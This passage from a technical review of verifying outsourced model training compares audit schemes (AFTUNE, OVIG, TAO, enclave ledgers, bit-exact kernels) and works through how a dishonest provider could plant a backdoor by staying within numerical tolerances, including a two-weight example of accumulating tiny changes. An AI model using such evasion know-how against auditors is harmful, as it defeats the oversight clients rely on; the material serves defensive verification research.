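$$L > \frac{(C_{\text{train}}-C_{\text{dev}})+(1-p)V}{p-\eta} - R.$$

Take a job that pays $1,200 and costs $1,000 to do honestly, with 1,000 intervals and $\eta=0.005$, the value Su and colleagues use.

| What the provider does | Intervals checked | Chance of detection | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips 10% of the intervals and saves $100 | 10 | 65% | none |
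| Plants a backdoor worth $50,000 in one interval | 10 | 1% | $9.9 million |
| Plants the same backdoor | 500 | 50% | $49,300 |

The provider that skips work would risk a $1,200 payment to save $100, so the threat of losing the payment is enough to deter it. Su and colleagues still want the deposit to cover the audit committee's fee. Deterring the backdoor would take a deposit of $9.9 million, which no fine-tuning company would put up for a $1,200 job. If $p$ falls to $\eta$ or below, no deposit works, because the audit then punishes honest providers at least as often as dishonest ones.

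The deposits that Su and colleagues publish are much lower. For a run of a million steps in 500 intervals, they list about $2,436 when the committee audits 1% of the intervals, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. Each figure equals $24.34 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's cost. The condition gives the same figures for a provider that gains $24.34 by cheating in one interval, if honest providers never fail and the reward is left out. With $\eta=0.005$, the first term of the 1% figure would double to nearly $4,900. A backdoor worth thousands of dollars would raise all the figures in proportion.

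The value of $\eta$ also depends on the size of the audit. If rounding would make $r$ of an honest provider's $K$ intervals fail, an audit of $q$ intervals rejects the provider with probability

$$\eta = 1-\frac{\binom{K-r}{q}}{\binom{K}{q}},$$

which is the detection formula again, with falsely rejected intervals in place of bad ones. At an audit share of 5%, the committee replays 25 of the 500 intervals. A single interval that fails because of rounding then gives the honest provider a 5% chance of losing its deposit, ten times the assumed value. More checks catch more cheats, but they also require a more accurate test.

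The condition assumes that the provider cares about money and that the client can estimate $V$. A large company with many customers can use its reputation as a deposit. An employee who plants a backdoor isn't risking a deposit of their own, and may not care whether the company loses its deposit.

### When a few bad steps do little harm

Ge and colleagues base their threshold of 50 bad steps on experiments in which attackers steer the private model towards one trained without noise. The attackers used three methods, which aimed at the noise-free model's state at the same point in training, its closest earlier or later state, or its final state. Ge and colleagues tested each method on eight combinations of language model and task, allowing 40, 50 or 60 bad steps, for a total of 72 attacked runs.

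The best attacks recovered only a small part of the performance lost to noise. GPT-2 Medium was trained to turn restaurant data into sentences, which were scored on their overlap with human-written ones. It scored 0.614 with honest private training and 0.668 without noise, and the best of its nine attacked runs scored 0.623. On CIFAR-10, runs with 40, 50 and 60 bad steps changed accuracy by +0.20, −0.24 and −0.21 percentage points respectively, which looks like chance.

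They also tested whether models leaked more about their training data when the provider cheated. Membership inference attacks are used to guess whether a given record was in that data. On models trained on shopping records, one such attack scored 0.52 whether or not the provider had cheated, and 0.62 when the model was trained without noise. Random guessing would score 0.5. A second kind of membership inference attack gave less stable scores, but they were again similar for cheating and honest providers.

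These results cover a company that cheats to get a better model. The theorem in the same paper covers the worst case, and it is alarming. The strength of differential privacy is a number $\varepsilon$: adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a tiny allowance. Smaller is better, and $\varepsilon=2$ gives a factor of about 7. If a provider cheats in $M$ of $T$ steps on a dataset of $N$ records, Ge and colleagues find that the guarantee weakens to about $\varepsilon'$, where

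$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{1+\frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2-1)}.$$

The $4N^2$ comes from comparing a bad step with an honest one. Let $C$ be the cap on each record's gradient and $B$ the number of records in a batch. In an honest step, a given record is in the batch with probability $B/N$ and can then change the average gradient by at most $C/B$, so its influence is on the order of $C/N$. In a bad step, the GPU can send a gradient of length $C$ in one direction if the record is in the dataset and in the opposite direction if it isn't. These two gradients differ by $2C$, which is $2N$ times the record's influence in an honest step. Privacy losses add up by their squares, so one bad step can leak as much private information as $4N^2$ honest ones.

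Ge and colleagues say that the factor can reach the hundreds, but in their own experiments it would be much larger. One of their datasets, of paired questions from Quora, has 363,846 records, and training takes 14,210 steps. With 50 bad steps, the factor is about 43,000, and $\varepsilon$ goes from 2 to about 86,000, which gives no protection. Even one bad step gives a factor of about 6,000. In that experiment, the noise along any one direction is typically $0.0025C$, so a difference of $2C$ would be about 800 times the noise. The enclave would detect such a step only if it randomly selected that step to check, which has a 10% chance.

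Ge and colleagues respond that this attack doesn't help a company that wants a more accurate model, because it uses the whole gradient on one person. If a false gradient averages the contributions of $\kappa$ people, so that each can change it by at most $2C/\kappa$, the term $4N^2$ becomes $4N^2/\kappa^2$. In the Quora example, the factor falls to about 43 for $\kappa=1{,}000$ and to about 1.005 when $\kappa$ equals the size of the dataset. They add that a gradient can draw on many people's data and still depend heavily on one person's, so using many people's data doesn't guarantee the lower factor.

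Whether tolerating 50 bad steps is acceptable depends on whom the regulator is worried about. The experiments support that threshold for a company that only wants better accuracy, at the privacy levels Ge and colleagues tested, but not for an insider who wants the model to reveal whether a particular patient was in the data. Catching a single bad step with 99% probability would require checking 99% of the steps, so the enclave would do nearly all the training itself.

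## Setting the numerical tolerance and limiting its abuse

The detection formulas assume that a bad block always fails its replay, but whether it does depends on the tolerance. Honest providers fail if the tolerance is too small, but if it is too large, a provider can hide changes within it, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

### Why honest results differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. The format bfloat16, which is common in AI, uses 16 bits and keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore has two possible results:

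$$(256+1)+1 \to 256+1 \to 256, \qquad 256+(1+1) \to 256+2 \to 258.$$

On the left, the format can't represent 257, so the sum rounds back to 256, and the same happens when the second 1 is added. On the right, the two 1s are added together before 256 is included. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the grouping can change the result. The 32-bit format float32 has the same problem on a smaller scale. It keeps 24 binary digits, so the first whole number it can't represent is 16,777,217.

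An output of a layer in a language model is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU divides this sum among many threads and then combines their partial results, while the CPU in an enclave has few threads and groups the terms differently, so the two results can differ. Ge and colleagues list further causes: the GPU and CPU use different mathematical libraries, round at different points, and merge operations differently (a merged multiplication and addition rounds once instead of twice). Even the same GPU can give different results on two runs, as Yao, Su and colleagues note in *TAO* (2026), a scheme for checking a neural network's answers without trusted hardware.

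A tiny difference can also grow. GPU routines usually add in float32, then round the total to bfloat16. Two totals just on either side of a rounding boundary become neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, which can be 0.8% apart. In private training, where the GPU caps the length of each example's gradient, Ge and colleagues trace the largest differences between honest runs mainly to examples whose gradients are almost exactly as long as the cap.

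Bit-exact methods avoid the problem by making both sides round identically, but they restrict the hardware and software. Everyone else needs a tolerance.

### Rounding errors in AFTUNE

AFTUNE measures how far a replay is from the record by the relative $L^2$ error, which is the length of the difference between the recorded and recomputed tensors divided by the length of the recorded one. If the provider recorded $y=(3,\,4)$ and the enclave computes $\hat y=(3,\,4.01)$, the difference has length 0.01 and the recorded tensor has length 5, so the error is 0.2%.

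Jin and colleagues measured this error for honest training in bfloat16, using the layer whose weights had the largest error. The errors were small, but they grew with the number of layers and steps in a block because rounding errors build up over a replay. Larger blocks therefore need a looser tolerance, although they save hashing time and storage.

The number format matters more than the block size. When the enclave checked a finished model's answers, switching from bfloat16 to float32 made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

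Jin and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could make changes small enough to pass as these errors. For inference, they searched for the smallest changes to the recorded activations that would change the model's answer, allowing changes at every boundary between layer blocks at once. In bfloat16, many successful changes were about as small as an honest provider's rounding errors, so any tolerance strict enough to catch them would also reject many honest providers. In float32, the rounding errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest successful change. They conclude that checking inference requires at least float32. Standard GPUs support it, but a provider that normally runs its models in bfloat16 would need twice as much memory for the weights.

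For training, they searched for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model get one chosen example wrong. These changes were orders of magnitude larger than the replay errors, even in bfloat16. They therefore consider training checks safe in that format.

This conclusion is less certain than the one about inference. The search found that changes of a certain size are enough for an attack, but a better search might find smaller changes that also work. The search also covered only changes to the weights, although the provider records activations during training too. Suppose the provider shifts the output of layer 4 by slightly less than the tolerance and passes the shifted values on to layer 5. The block for layers 1 to 4 passes because the shift is within the tolerance, and the block for layers 5 to 8 passes because its weights follow correctly from its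 recorded input. Comparing weights doesn't reveal the shift, and in bfloat16 the tolerance for activations probably has to be about as loose in training as in the inference test.

The errors in the weights may also be small simply because many updates were rounded away. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.00001, one update should move the weight from 0.5 to 0.50004, but the next bfloat16 number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so the weight stays at 0.5. AFTUNE's checkpoints for plain gradient descent contain two bytes per weight and no more precise copy, so many updates in these experiments probably disappeared in the same way. The GPU and the enclave agree perfectly on any weight that neither of them changes, but that agreement doesn't show how large the errors would be in a run that changes the weights more.

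### Using the tolerance again in every block

The most serious weakness of a tolerance is that a provider can exploit it in more than one block. The enclave starts each block from the state the provider recorded, including any change hidden in the previous block, so the comparison measures only what the provider added in the current block.

A model with two weights shows how far this can go. Its output is

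$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the ordinary input and $x_2$ is 1 if a secret trigger phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The agreed training data never contains the phrase, so the gradient for $w_2$ is always zero and honest training leaves $w_2$ at its starting value of 0. Let $w_1$ stay at 1, and let the client accept a relative error of 0.1%. The provider trains honestly but adds 0.0005 to $w_2$ at the end of every step block.

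| Step block | Recorded $w_2$ at the start | $w_2$ after the replay | Recorded $w_2$ at the end | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.5000 | 0.045% |

Every block passes, yet the trigger phrase now changes the output by 0.5, while ordinary inputs give the same output as before. Checking more blocks doesn't help the client, because none of them fails and the number of bad blocks in the detection formulas is therefore zero.

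Ordinary rounding errors accumulate more slowly because they point in varying directions and partly cancel. A thousand random errors of 0.0005 would typically add up to about 0.016, whereas the provider's changes add up to 0.5.

The provider would achieve much less by pushing a weight that the training data constrains. In the earlier one-weight model, each training step removes 40% of any deviation from the best value. If the provider adds the same small amount after every step, the deviation never exceeds 2.5 times that amount. Backdoors avoid this correction because the training data contains no examples of the trigger.

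Jin and colleagues compare the rounding error of one block with the whole change that an attack on the weights needs. This covers a provider who makes the entire change within one block, but they don't test one who spreads it over many step blocks. Their runs on Llama-3.1-8B had only 16 step blocks, so a provider could have accumulated at most about 16 times the tolerance. The job of three epochs over 100,000 samples has 2,344 step blocks, so a provider could make a change 1,000 times as large as the tolerance while staying within the tolerance in each block.

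Replaying several blocks together would make the accumulation visible. If the enclave started from the weights before block 1 and used the weights it computed itself through block 10, $w_2$ would be off by 0.005, or 0.5%, which is five times the tolerance. Honest errors also grow over a longer replay, but more slowly if they partly cancel. The client would have to calibrate a separate tolerance for these longer replays.

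### Why a single distance is a weak test

The verifier in proof-of-learning, from 2021, judged a replayed stretch of training by a single distance, accepting it if the recorded and replayed final weights differed by less than a threshold. Su and colleagues recount later work showing that attackers could exploit loose thresholds, especially when the checkpoints were far apart.

Su and colleagues tested a version of this check. They set the threshold to the largest $L^2$ distance between honest runs, then had an attacker train a model and try to change 100 of its correct predictions. They picked predictions where the model's second choice was almost as likely as its first. The attacker knew the check and pushed the model towards the second choice as strongly as the threshold allowed.

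| Steps replayed at a time | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of the chosen predictions that the attacker changed while still passing the check. BERT-large is an older language model from Google, and ResNet-152 recognises images. The attacks mostly worked better over longer stretches because honest runs drift further apart over more steps, so the verifier has to raise the threshold.

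AFTUNE also compares weights by $L^2$ distance, but by default it replays only eight steps at a time, and it compares the activations and gradients at every step as well. The table therefore doesn't measure AFTUNE's security, but it suggests that anyone who lengthens the blocks to save storage should repeat the attack tests with the new tolerance.

A single distance also doesn't show how the errors are spread across the entries. The $L^2$ distance is 1 if a million entries are each off by 0.001, and it is also 1 if one entry is off by 1 and the rest match exactly. Many small errors are typical of rounding, while one large error suggests that someone changed a particular weight.

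### Calibrating on honest runs

In OVIG, Su and colleagues replace the single distance with a profile of gradient differences. The verifier replays an interval to get its own final weights. It then computes the loss gradient on the same batch with its own weights and with the provider's, and compares the two gradients entry by entry.

Gradients can reveal differences that are hard to detect in the weights, because a small learning rate shrinks every change on its way into the weights. For a small difference $\delta W$ between the two sets of weights, the gradients differ by about

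$$g(W+\delta W)-g(W) \approx H\,\delta W,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how sharply it curves. Two differences of equal length can therefore give very different results. A change along a steep direction, where it affects the loss strongly, counts for more than one along a flat direction.

To find out how large the differences are in honest training, OVIG repeats the same training intervals on ten types of accelerator, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The calibration works as follows:

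1. For each entry of the gradient, take the largest difference found on any device in any interval.
2. Sort these values and read off the percentiles from the 1st to the 100th, such as the difference that 90% of the entries stay below.
3. Do the same for relative differences, which divide each difference by the size of the gradient entry.
4. Multiply both profiles by three as a safety margin.

A provider's interval passes only if its differences stay below both profiles at every percentile. Percentiles can distinguish errors that have the same $L^2$ distance. A million errors of 0.001 and a single error of 1 both give a distance of 1, but the small errors put every percentile at 0.001, while the single error raises only the maximum and leaves nearly all percentiles at zero.

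This advantage shrinks when the verifier compares only a random sample of 200,000 of the 24.9 million entries, because each entry then has less than a 1% chance of being checked. The sample would almost certainly include some of a thousand altered entries, but it would usually miss all of them if the provider changed only a handful.

To measure false rejections, Su and colleagues calibrated the profiles on the first 100 steps of a run and applied them, without the safety margin, to the next 3,000 honest steps. They tested seven combinations of model and settings, including language, image-recognition and image-generation models. No combination had more than 13 failures in the 3,000 steps (0.433%). Calibrating on early steps makes the check more lenient, because honest differences are larger at the start of training.

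They also tested whether profiles remain valid when the job changes, this time with the safety margin. Changing the GPU that performs the replay caused no false rejections in 1,000 intervals, and changing the input length or the set of trained layers caused at most one. Changing the dataset caused more, but only in one direction. Profiles calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals from a general instruction dataset, while profiles calibrated on the general dataset rejected none of the mathematics intervals.

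The 1.1% rate applies to each interval. If it also held for longer intervals, an honest provider audited on 25 of them would have about a 24% chance of failing and losing its deposit. The client should therefore calibrate the tolerance on the dataset it is paying the provider to use.

### How attackers fared against the profiles

Crude shortcuts, such as leaving out part of each batch, exceeded the profiles by average factors of about 700 to more than two million. The important test used an attacker who knows the profiles and stays just inside them. With no check, this attacker changed 86% of the predictions it targeted on Qwen3-4B and all of them on BERT-large and ResNet-152. Under OVIG, it changed none on any model at any interval length up to 2,000 steps.

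This experiment also gives some evidence about how the effect accumulates over steps, because the attacker used the full tolerance in each of 100 consecutive steps. On Qwen3-4B, the attack closed only about 1/70,000 of the typical gap between the model's first and second choices. If the effect kept growing in proportion to the number of steps, closing the gap would take about seven million steps, far more than any fine-tuning job in these experiments used.

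However, the result applies only to the kind of change that this attacker made, and the gradient check can miss others. In the two-weight model, ordinary training batches have $x_2=0$, so $w_2$ has no effect on the output, the loss or either gradient. A provider could change $w_2$ from 0 to 0.5 in a single interval, and the two gradients would still be identical. Real networks can also have directions in which changing the weights hardly affects the loss on ordinary data, although they don't separate a backdoor from everything else so neatly.

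Su and colleagues therefore say that OVIG is meant to detect only "gradient-visible deviations", those that change the gradient by more than the profiles allow. Comparing the weights would catch the jump to 0.5, since the relative error would be about 45%. A careful client would compare both, because gradients are better for detecting small changes that matter to the loss and weights are better for detecting large ones that ordinary data doesn't reveal.

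### Bounds for a single operation

Yao and colleagues narrow the comparison much further, to a single operation such as one matrix product. In TAO, a provider runs a publicly available model and posts the answer. A challenger who gets a noticeably different result can start a dispute. The two sides repeatedly divide the computation into parts and pick the first part whose outputs disagree, until only one operation remains. They agree on that operation's inputs, so errors from earlier operations don't affect the comparison.

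The allowed error for a single operation can come from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, without any calibration. If a computer adds $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ one after another and gets $\hat s$ instead of the exact sum $s$, then

$$|\hat s-s| \le \gamma_{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k=\frac{ku}{1-ku},$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, about $6\times10^{-8}$ in float32. For 4,096 numbers, the factor $\gamma$ is about 0.024%.

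This worst case assumes that every rounding error goes in the same direction. If the errors are treated as random, some cancel out, and the factor falls to about $4u\sqrt{k}$ with a probability above 99.9%. For 4,096 numbers, that is 0.0015%, 16 times smaller than the worst case. Real errors are even smaller. Yao and colleagues ran the models on four types of GPU and found that for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times below the worst-case bounds. They therefore also calibrated percentile thresholds for each operation, much as in OVIG.

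An attacker then tried to change a model's answer by altering the result of each operation within the allowed error. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded and gives a range where the success rate depended on how unlikely the desired answer originally was.

| Model | Worst-case bound | Bound with random roundings | Calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 15–59% | 0% | 0% |
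| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6–13% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |

A mathematically correct bound can therefore be too loose to be safe. The calibrated thresholds stopped every attack, even when Yao and colleagues made them three times as loose, and they rejected none of 1,000 honest runs. However, a committee with an honest majority has to apply them, whereas anyone can verify the theoretical bounds.

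With the calibrated thresholds tripled, the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B closed about 10% of the gap to the desired answer on average, compared with about 4% at the original thresholds. Small allowances in many operations therefore add up, though not by enough to change an answer in one pass through the network. The experiments cover inference, where each question starts from the same committed weights, whereas in training whatever the provider gains in one step carries over to the next.

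### Charging every tolerated difference

Ge and colleagues address accumulation directly with a limit on the whole run. Their enclave compares the GPU's averaged gradient with its own at each step it checks, and measures the difference in units of the cap $C$.

Honest differences were tiny on nearly all steps but about ten times larger on a few rare ones. A single tolerance suits only one of these cases. If it fits the ordinary steps, honest runs fail on the rare ones, and if it fits the rare steps, the provider gets a generous allowance on every step. The enclave therefore uses two thresholds:

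1. It recomputes the gradient in float32. If the difference is below the lower threshold, it accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total. The run ends if the total exceeds a limit.
2. If the difference is larger, it recomputes the gradient in the more precise 64-bit format float64, in case its own rounding caused the disagreement. If the new difference is below the upper threshold, it accepts the step and counts it. The run ends if there are too many such steps.
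3. If the difference is still above the upper threshold, the run ends immediately.

The running total and the count track how close a provider is to its limit. An honest provider approaches the limit slowly because most of its differences are far below the lower threshold. A provider that stays just under the threshold at every step passes each individual check but soon reaches the limit.

Ge and colleagues calibrated the limits on honest runs of three kinds of model. The thresholds and totals below are in units of $C$.

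| | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 0.00160 | 0.00174 | 0.00073 |
| Upper threshold | 0.01185 | 0.00489 | 0.00146 |
| Limit on the running total | 0.088 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Steps allowed above the lower threshold | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| Budget for the whole run | 5.48 | 9.50 | 2.51 |

The small image model trained on CIFAR-10 had no rare large differences, so its enclave skips the float64 calculation and applies the upper threshold to the float32 result.

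The last row gives an upper limit on the deviation a provider can hide within the tolerance over a complete run, including the steps that the enclave doesn't check. The chance that a provider hides more than this and still gets its certificate is at most 5%. For RoBERTa, the enclave checks a tenth of the steps, so a running total of 0.088 gives an estimated total of about 0.88 for the whole run. Allowing for the provider being lucky in which steps are checked raises this to 1.37. Similarly, 25 counted steps give an estimate of about 250 in the whole run, or up to 347 with luck. The provider can hide a deviation of up to 0.01185 in each of these, or 4.11 in total. Adding this to 1.37 gives the limit of 5.48.

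Without the ledgers, a provider could use the upper threshold at all 14,210 steps of one RoBERTa run and hide 168 units. The result holds even if the provider adapts to everything that has happened so far, as long as it sends each gradient before the enclave decides whether to check that step.

The budget also depends on how many steps the enclave checks. For the CIFAR-10 model, the same limits give a budget of 5.05 units at 5% of steps and 12.66 at 2%. Checking fewer steps saves time but allows more deviation to go undetected.

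### What one unit is worth

One unit is a deviation whose length equals the cap. To measure how much such a deviation helps an attacker, Ge and colleagues took saved states from several points in training and compared two ways of pushing the model towards one trained without noise. The first replaced the whole gradient with the best permitted forgery, and the second changed the honest gradient by a fraction $r$ of a unit. The second had $r$ times the effect of the first, with a discrepancy below 0.1%.

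By hiding 5.48 units, a provider can therefore get the effect of about 5.5 fully forged steps without the enclave detecting it. If it wants the effect of 50 forged steps, it must still forge 44.5 steps that the enclave could detect. At a checking rate of 10%, the chance of detection falls from 99.5% to 99.1% for RoBERTa, and to 98.6% for GPT-2, which has a larger budget. For a company that only wants a more accurate model, the tolerance hardly weakens the check.

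This conversion is a measurement, not part of the guarantee, and applies only to the kind of attack that Ge and colleagues tested. An insider who wants the model to reveal one person's record could use the budget far more effectively. In the RoBERTa runs, a batch has 256 records, so each record can contribute at most 1/256 of a unit to the average. A budget of 5.48 units therefore equals one record's full contribution to about 1,400 batches, whereas in ten epochs of honest training each record appears in about ten batches. The ledgers limit the size of the hidden deviations but don't stop the provider from directing all of them at one person.

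The limits must also avoid rejecting honest providers, and Ge and colleagues aimed for at most one false rejection in 1,000 runs. After fixing the limits, they trained one new RoBERTa model and compared every step. The chance of rejecting that run was practically zero. They checked the limits for GPT-2 and the CIFAR-10 model only on the runs used to calibrate them. GPT-2 had the smallest margin, with one honest run expected to use 73% of its limit on the running total. If honest differences were 30% larger than in the calibration, false rejections would exceed the target.

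A new type of GPU or a change to the enclave's software therefore requires a new calibration. A longer run needs higher limits because the differences that arise in honest training also add up, and higher limits let a dishonest provider deviate more without being detected.

An AFTUNE client could keep a similar total over the blocks it replays, although Jin and colleagues don't propose this. In the two-weight example, each block deviates by about 0.05%. If honest blocks typically deviated by 0.01%, the average over just a few dozen replayed blocks would be clearly too high, even though each block passes. The client would need to know the average deviation of honest blocks for the provider's GPUs and the enclave's processor, and it would have to choose which blocks to replay at random so that the provider couldn't confine its changes to the rest.

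## Making the re-execution match bit for bit

If the replay were bit-exact, the enclave could rely on hashes alone, and the client would not need a tolerance or a calibration. The provider in the two-weight example, which built up a backdoor through tiny changes, would fail verification at the first altered block.

An exact match also shows how the provider did the computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) treats rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software. A provider that secretly uses another number format or software version will usually get different last digits, which would pass as noise if the check allowed a tolerance.

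The provider and the enclave must then round identically. They can use the same type of GPU, round off the digits on which they differ, or add numbers in an agreed order. Otherwise, the enclave has to simulate the provider's GPU.

### The same GPU type with deterministic kernels

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, such as a routine for multiplying matrices. Most kernels give identical results each time they run on the same type of GPU. The main exceptions use atomic additions, in which many groups of threads add their partial results to a shared total as soon as they finish. The finishing order varies from run to run, which changes how the total is rounded.

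Atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. Some of the gradients are sums of contributions from many positions, which different GPU processors compute. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel. The kernel's deterministic mode makes the processors add their contributions in a fixed order, and the time they spend waiting for their turns reduces the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

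Much of this waiting is avoidable. Suppose four processors each have something to add to each of four totals. If they all start with total 1, three of them have to wait. But if processor 1 starts with total 1, processor 2 with total 2 and so on, and each then moves to the next total, they never need the same one at the same time, and the order of additions is still fixed. Schedules based on this idea made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA's H800.

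A kernel can also give each group of threads its own buffer and add up the buffers afterwards in a fixed order. According to *TurboPairFormer* (2026), this avoids the waiting but takes more memory and an extra pass over the data. *FoldAttention* (2026) uses a sum that gives the same total in any order. With this method, the time for a training step of a one-billion-weight Llama model was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels, and three runs of 2,000 steps produced bit-identical weights. Qiang and colleagues explain that making the other operations in a language model deterministic adds little overhead, because those operations usually do each sum within one group of threads.

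Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 complete training steps bit for bit, including the optimizer, although they tested this only with LoRA.

How similar the two GPUs must be is partly an empirical question. Cankaya compared forward passes of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on seven GPU products. Two versions of the A100 matched exactly, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A100 and the A40 gave different results, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. On the A100, updating CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. Batch size can also change the result, because the software selects different kernels for different matrix shapes.

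A GPU with its own enclave can run the provider's GPU kernels, which a CPU enclave can't. In Cankaya's tests, an H100 in confidential mode matched a simulation of the chip in exactly the same cases as an H100 in normal mode, so confidential mode doesn't seem to affect the arithmetic. A client could therefore use one H100 in confidential mode to check a provider that trains on ordinary H100s. However, the tests covered only inference, and the provider would still have to train with deterministic kernels.

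### Rounding the differences away

When the trainer and the auditor have different types of GPU, both can compute more digits than they need and then drop the ones on which they disagree. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have both parties compute each layer in float64 and round its output to float32, in both the forward and the backward pass.

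Rounding alone doesn't guarantee that the trainer's and auditor's results match. Suppose both round to two decimal places. 1.23412 and 1.23409 both become 1.23. But if the trainer gets 1.23501 and the auditor gets 1.23499, they round to 1.24 and 1.23, although these values are closer together. The trainer therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

The trainer records a rounding direction only for results far enough from the nearest float32 number and writes "ignore" for the rest, because copying the direction for those could create a mismatch. For example, when rounding to two decimal places, a trainer with 1.23001 rounds down to 1.23, and an auditor with 1.22999 rounds up to the same number. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 1.22. For one layer-normalisation operation, the threshold was 0.499 of the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers, where 0.5 is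 exactly halfway. For a convolution it was 0.305, because convolutions add up many products and their results differ more between GPUs.

The method gave the trainer and auditor identical weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. The tests covered training the image model ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

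The main drawback is the size of the log. It took 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2, even after it was packed five entries to a byte and compressed. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so its full log would take about 7.5 TB for a model with only 23 million weights. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 25 roundings per step out of roughly 456 million entries. Rounding more coarsely removed even these disagreements in the tests, with little effect on the model, but they could still occur in another run.

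In a prototype, the log increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and auditing time by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Srivastava and colleagues list slow high-precision arithmetic as another limitation.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence. A trainer that knows the auditor's GPU can choose the rounding direction whenever a result is close to halfway. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer can only choose among models trained on the right data with the right settings. But their printed correction rule gives the trainer more control than that, because it makes the auditor follow the logged direction even when its own result is nowhere near halfway. A trainer could therefore enter false directions for millions of values. The auditor should follow the log only when its own result is close enough to halfway that an honest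 trainer's GPU could have rounded the other way. The trainer could then alter only the rare results that are close to halfway, each by one unit in the last digit.

*Verde* raises a different objection, that nothing guarantees that results from GPUs will differ only in the extra digits. A provider that trains in 16-bit numbers for speed would also have to switch to a slower format.

### Fixing the order of every sum

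The same paper introduces RepOps, a library that makes different chips do their additions in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum,

$$C_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{ik}B_{kj}.$$

The entries don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once. Within each entry, RepOps adds the products one after another from $k=1$ to $K$. The IEEE 754 standard defines the result of each addition and multiplication in float32, so all chips that follow it get the same bits. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, which chips and software libraries approximate differently.

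A CPU can follow the same instructions, so this method could work in an ordinary enclave. The developers have published a demonstration in which certain Llama models give identical results on a CPU and a GPU. However, the provider has to train with RepOps throughout, even if the enclave later replays only 1% of the run. The extra training time is considerable:

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
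| Training Llama-1B | A100 | 67% |
| Training Llama-1B | T4 | 374% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B with LoRA | A100 | 126% |
| Training DistilBERT, a small language model | A100 | 312% |

Smaller models slow down more because their sums contain less work that can run in parallel, and DistilBERT also uses operations that the developers hadn't optimised. These figures compare RepOps with ordinary float32 training. A provider that normally trains in bfloat16 would lose more speed, because it would also have to give up the GPU's tensor cores. These specialised units multiply matrices in formats with fewer digits and generally don't follow the IEEE standard. RepOps also works only on a single GPU.

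Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, fix the order of addition with a balanced tree instead of adding numbers one by one. The tree adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Summing 4,096 numbers this way takes 12 rounds instead of 4,095 successive additions. They built the tree into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. In tests on the H100 and the newer GB300, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler was free to choose the order. A CPU could follow the same tree, so the high overhead of RepOps probably isn't inherent in fixing the order.

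### How a tensor core adds

An enclave that simulates the GPU lets the provider keep its tensor cores and its usual number format. The simulation has to reproduce how a tensor core adds a small group of products to a running total:

1. It multiplies each pair of numbers without rounding.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It lines up all the numbers with that one and cuts off any digits beyond a fixed width.
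4. It adds the remaining digits exactly.
5. It converts the sum to float32, again cutting off digits instead of rounding.

Suppose the tensor core works in decimal and keeps three places, the running total is 4.000, and two products are 0.0006 each. The exact sum of all three is 4.0012, which would normally round to 4.001. The tensor core truncates both products to 0.000 before adding, so it returns 4.000.

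The group size and the width depend on the chip. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, modelled eleven GPUs and found these values for 16-bit inputs:

| GPU | Products per group | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |

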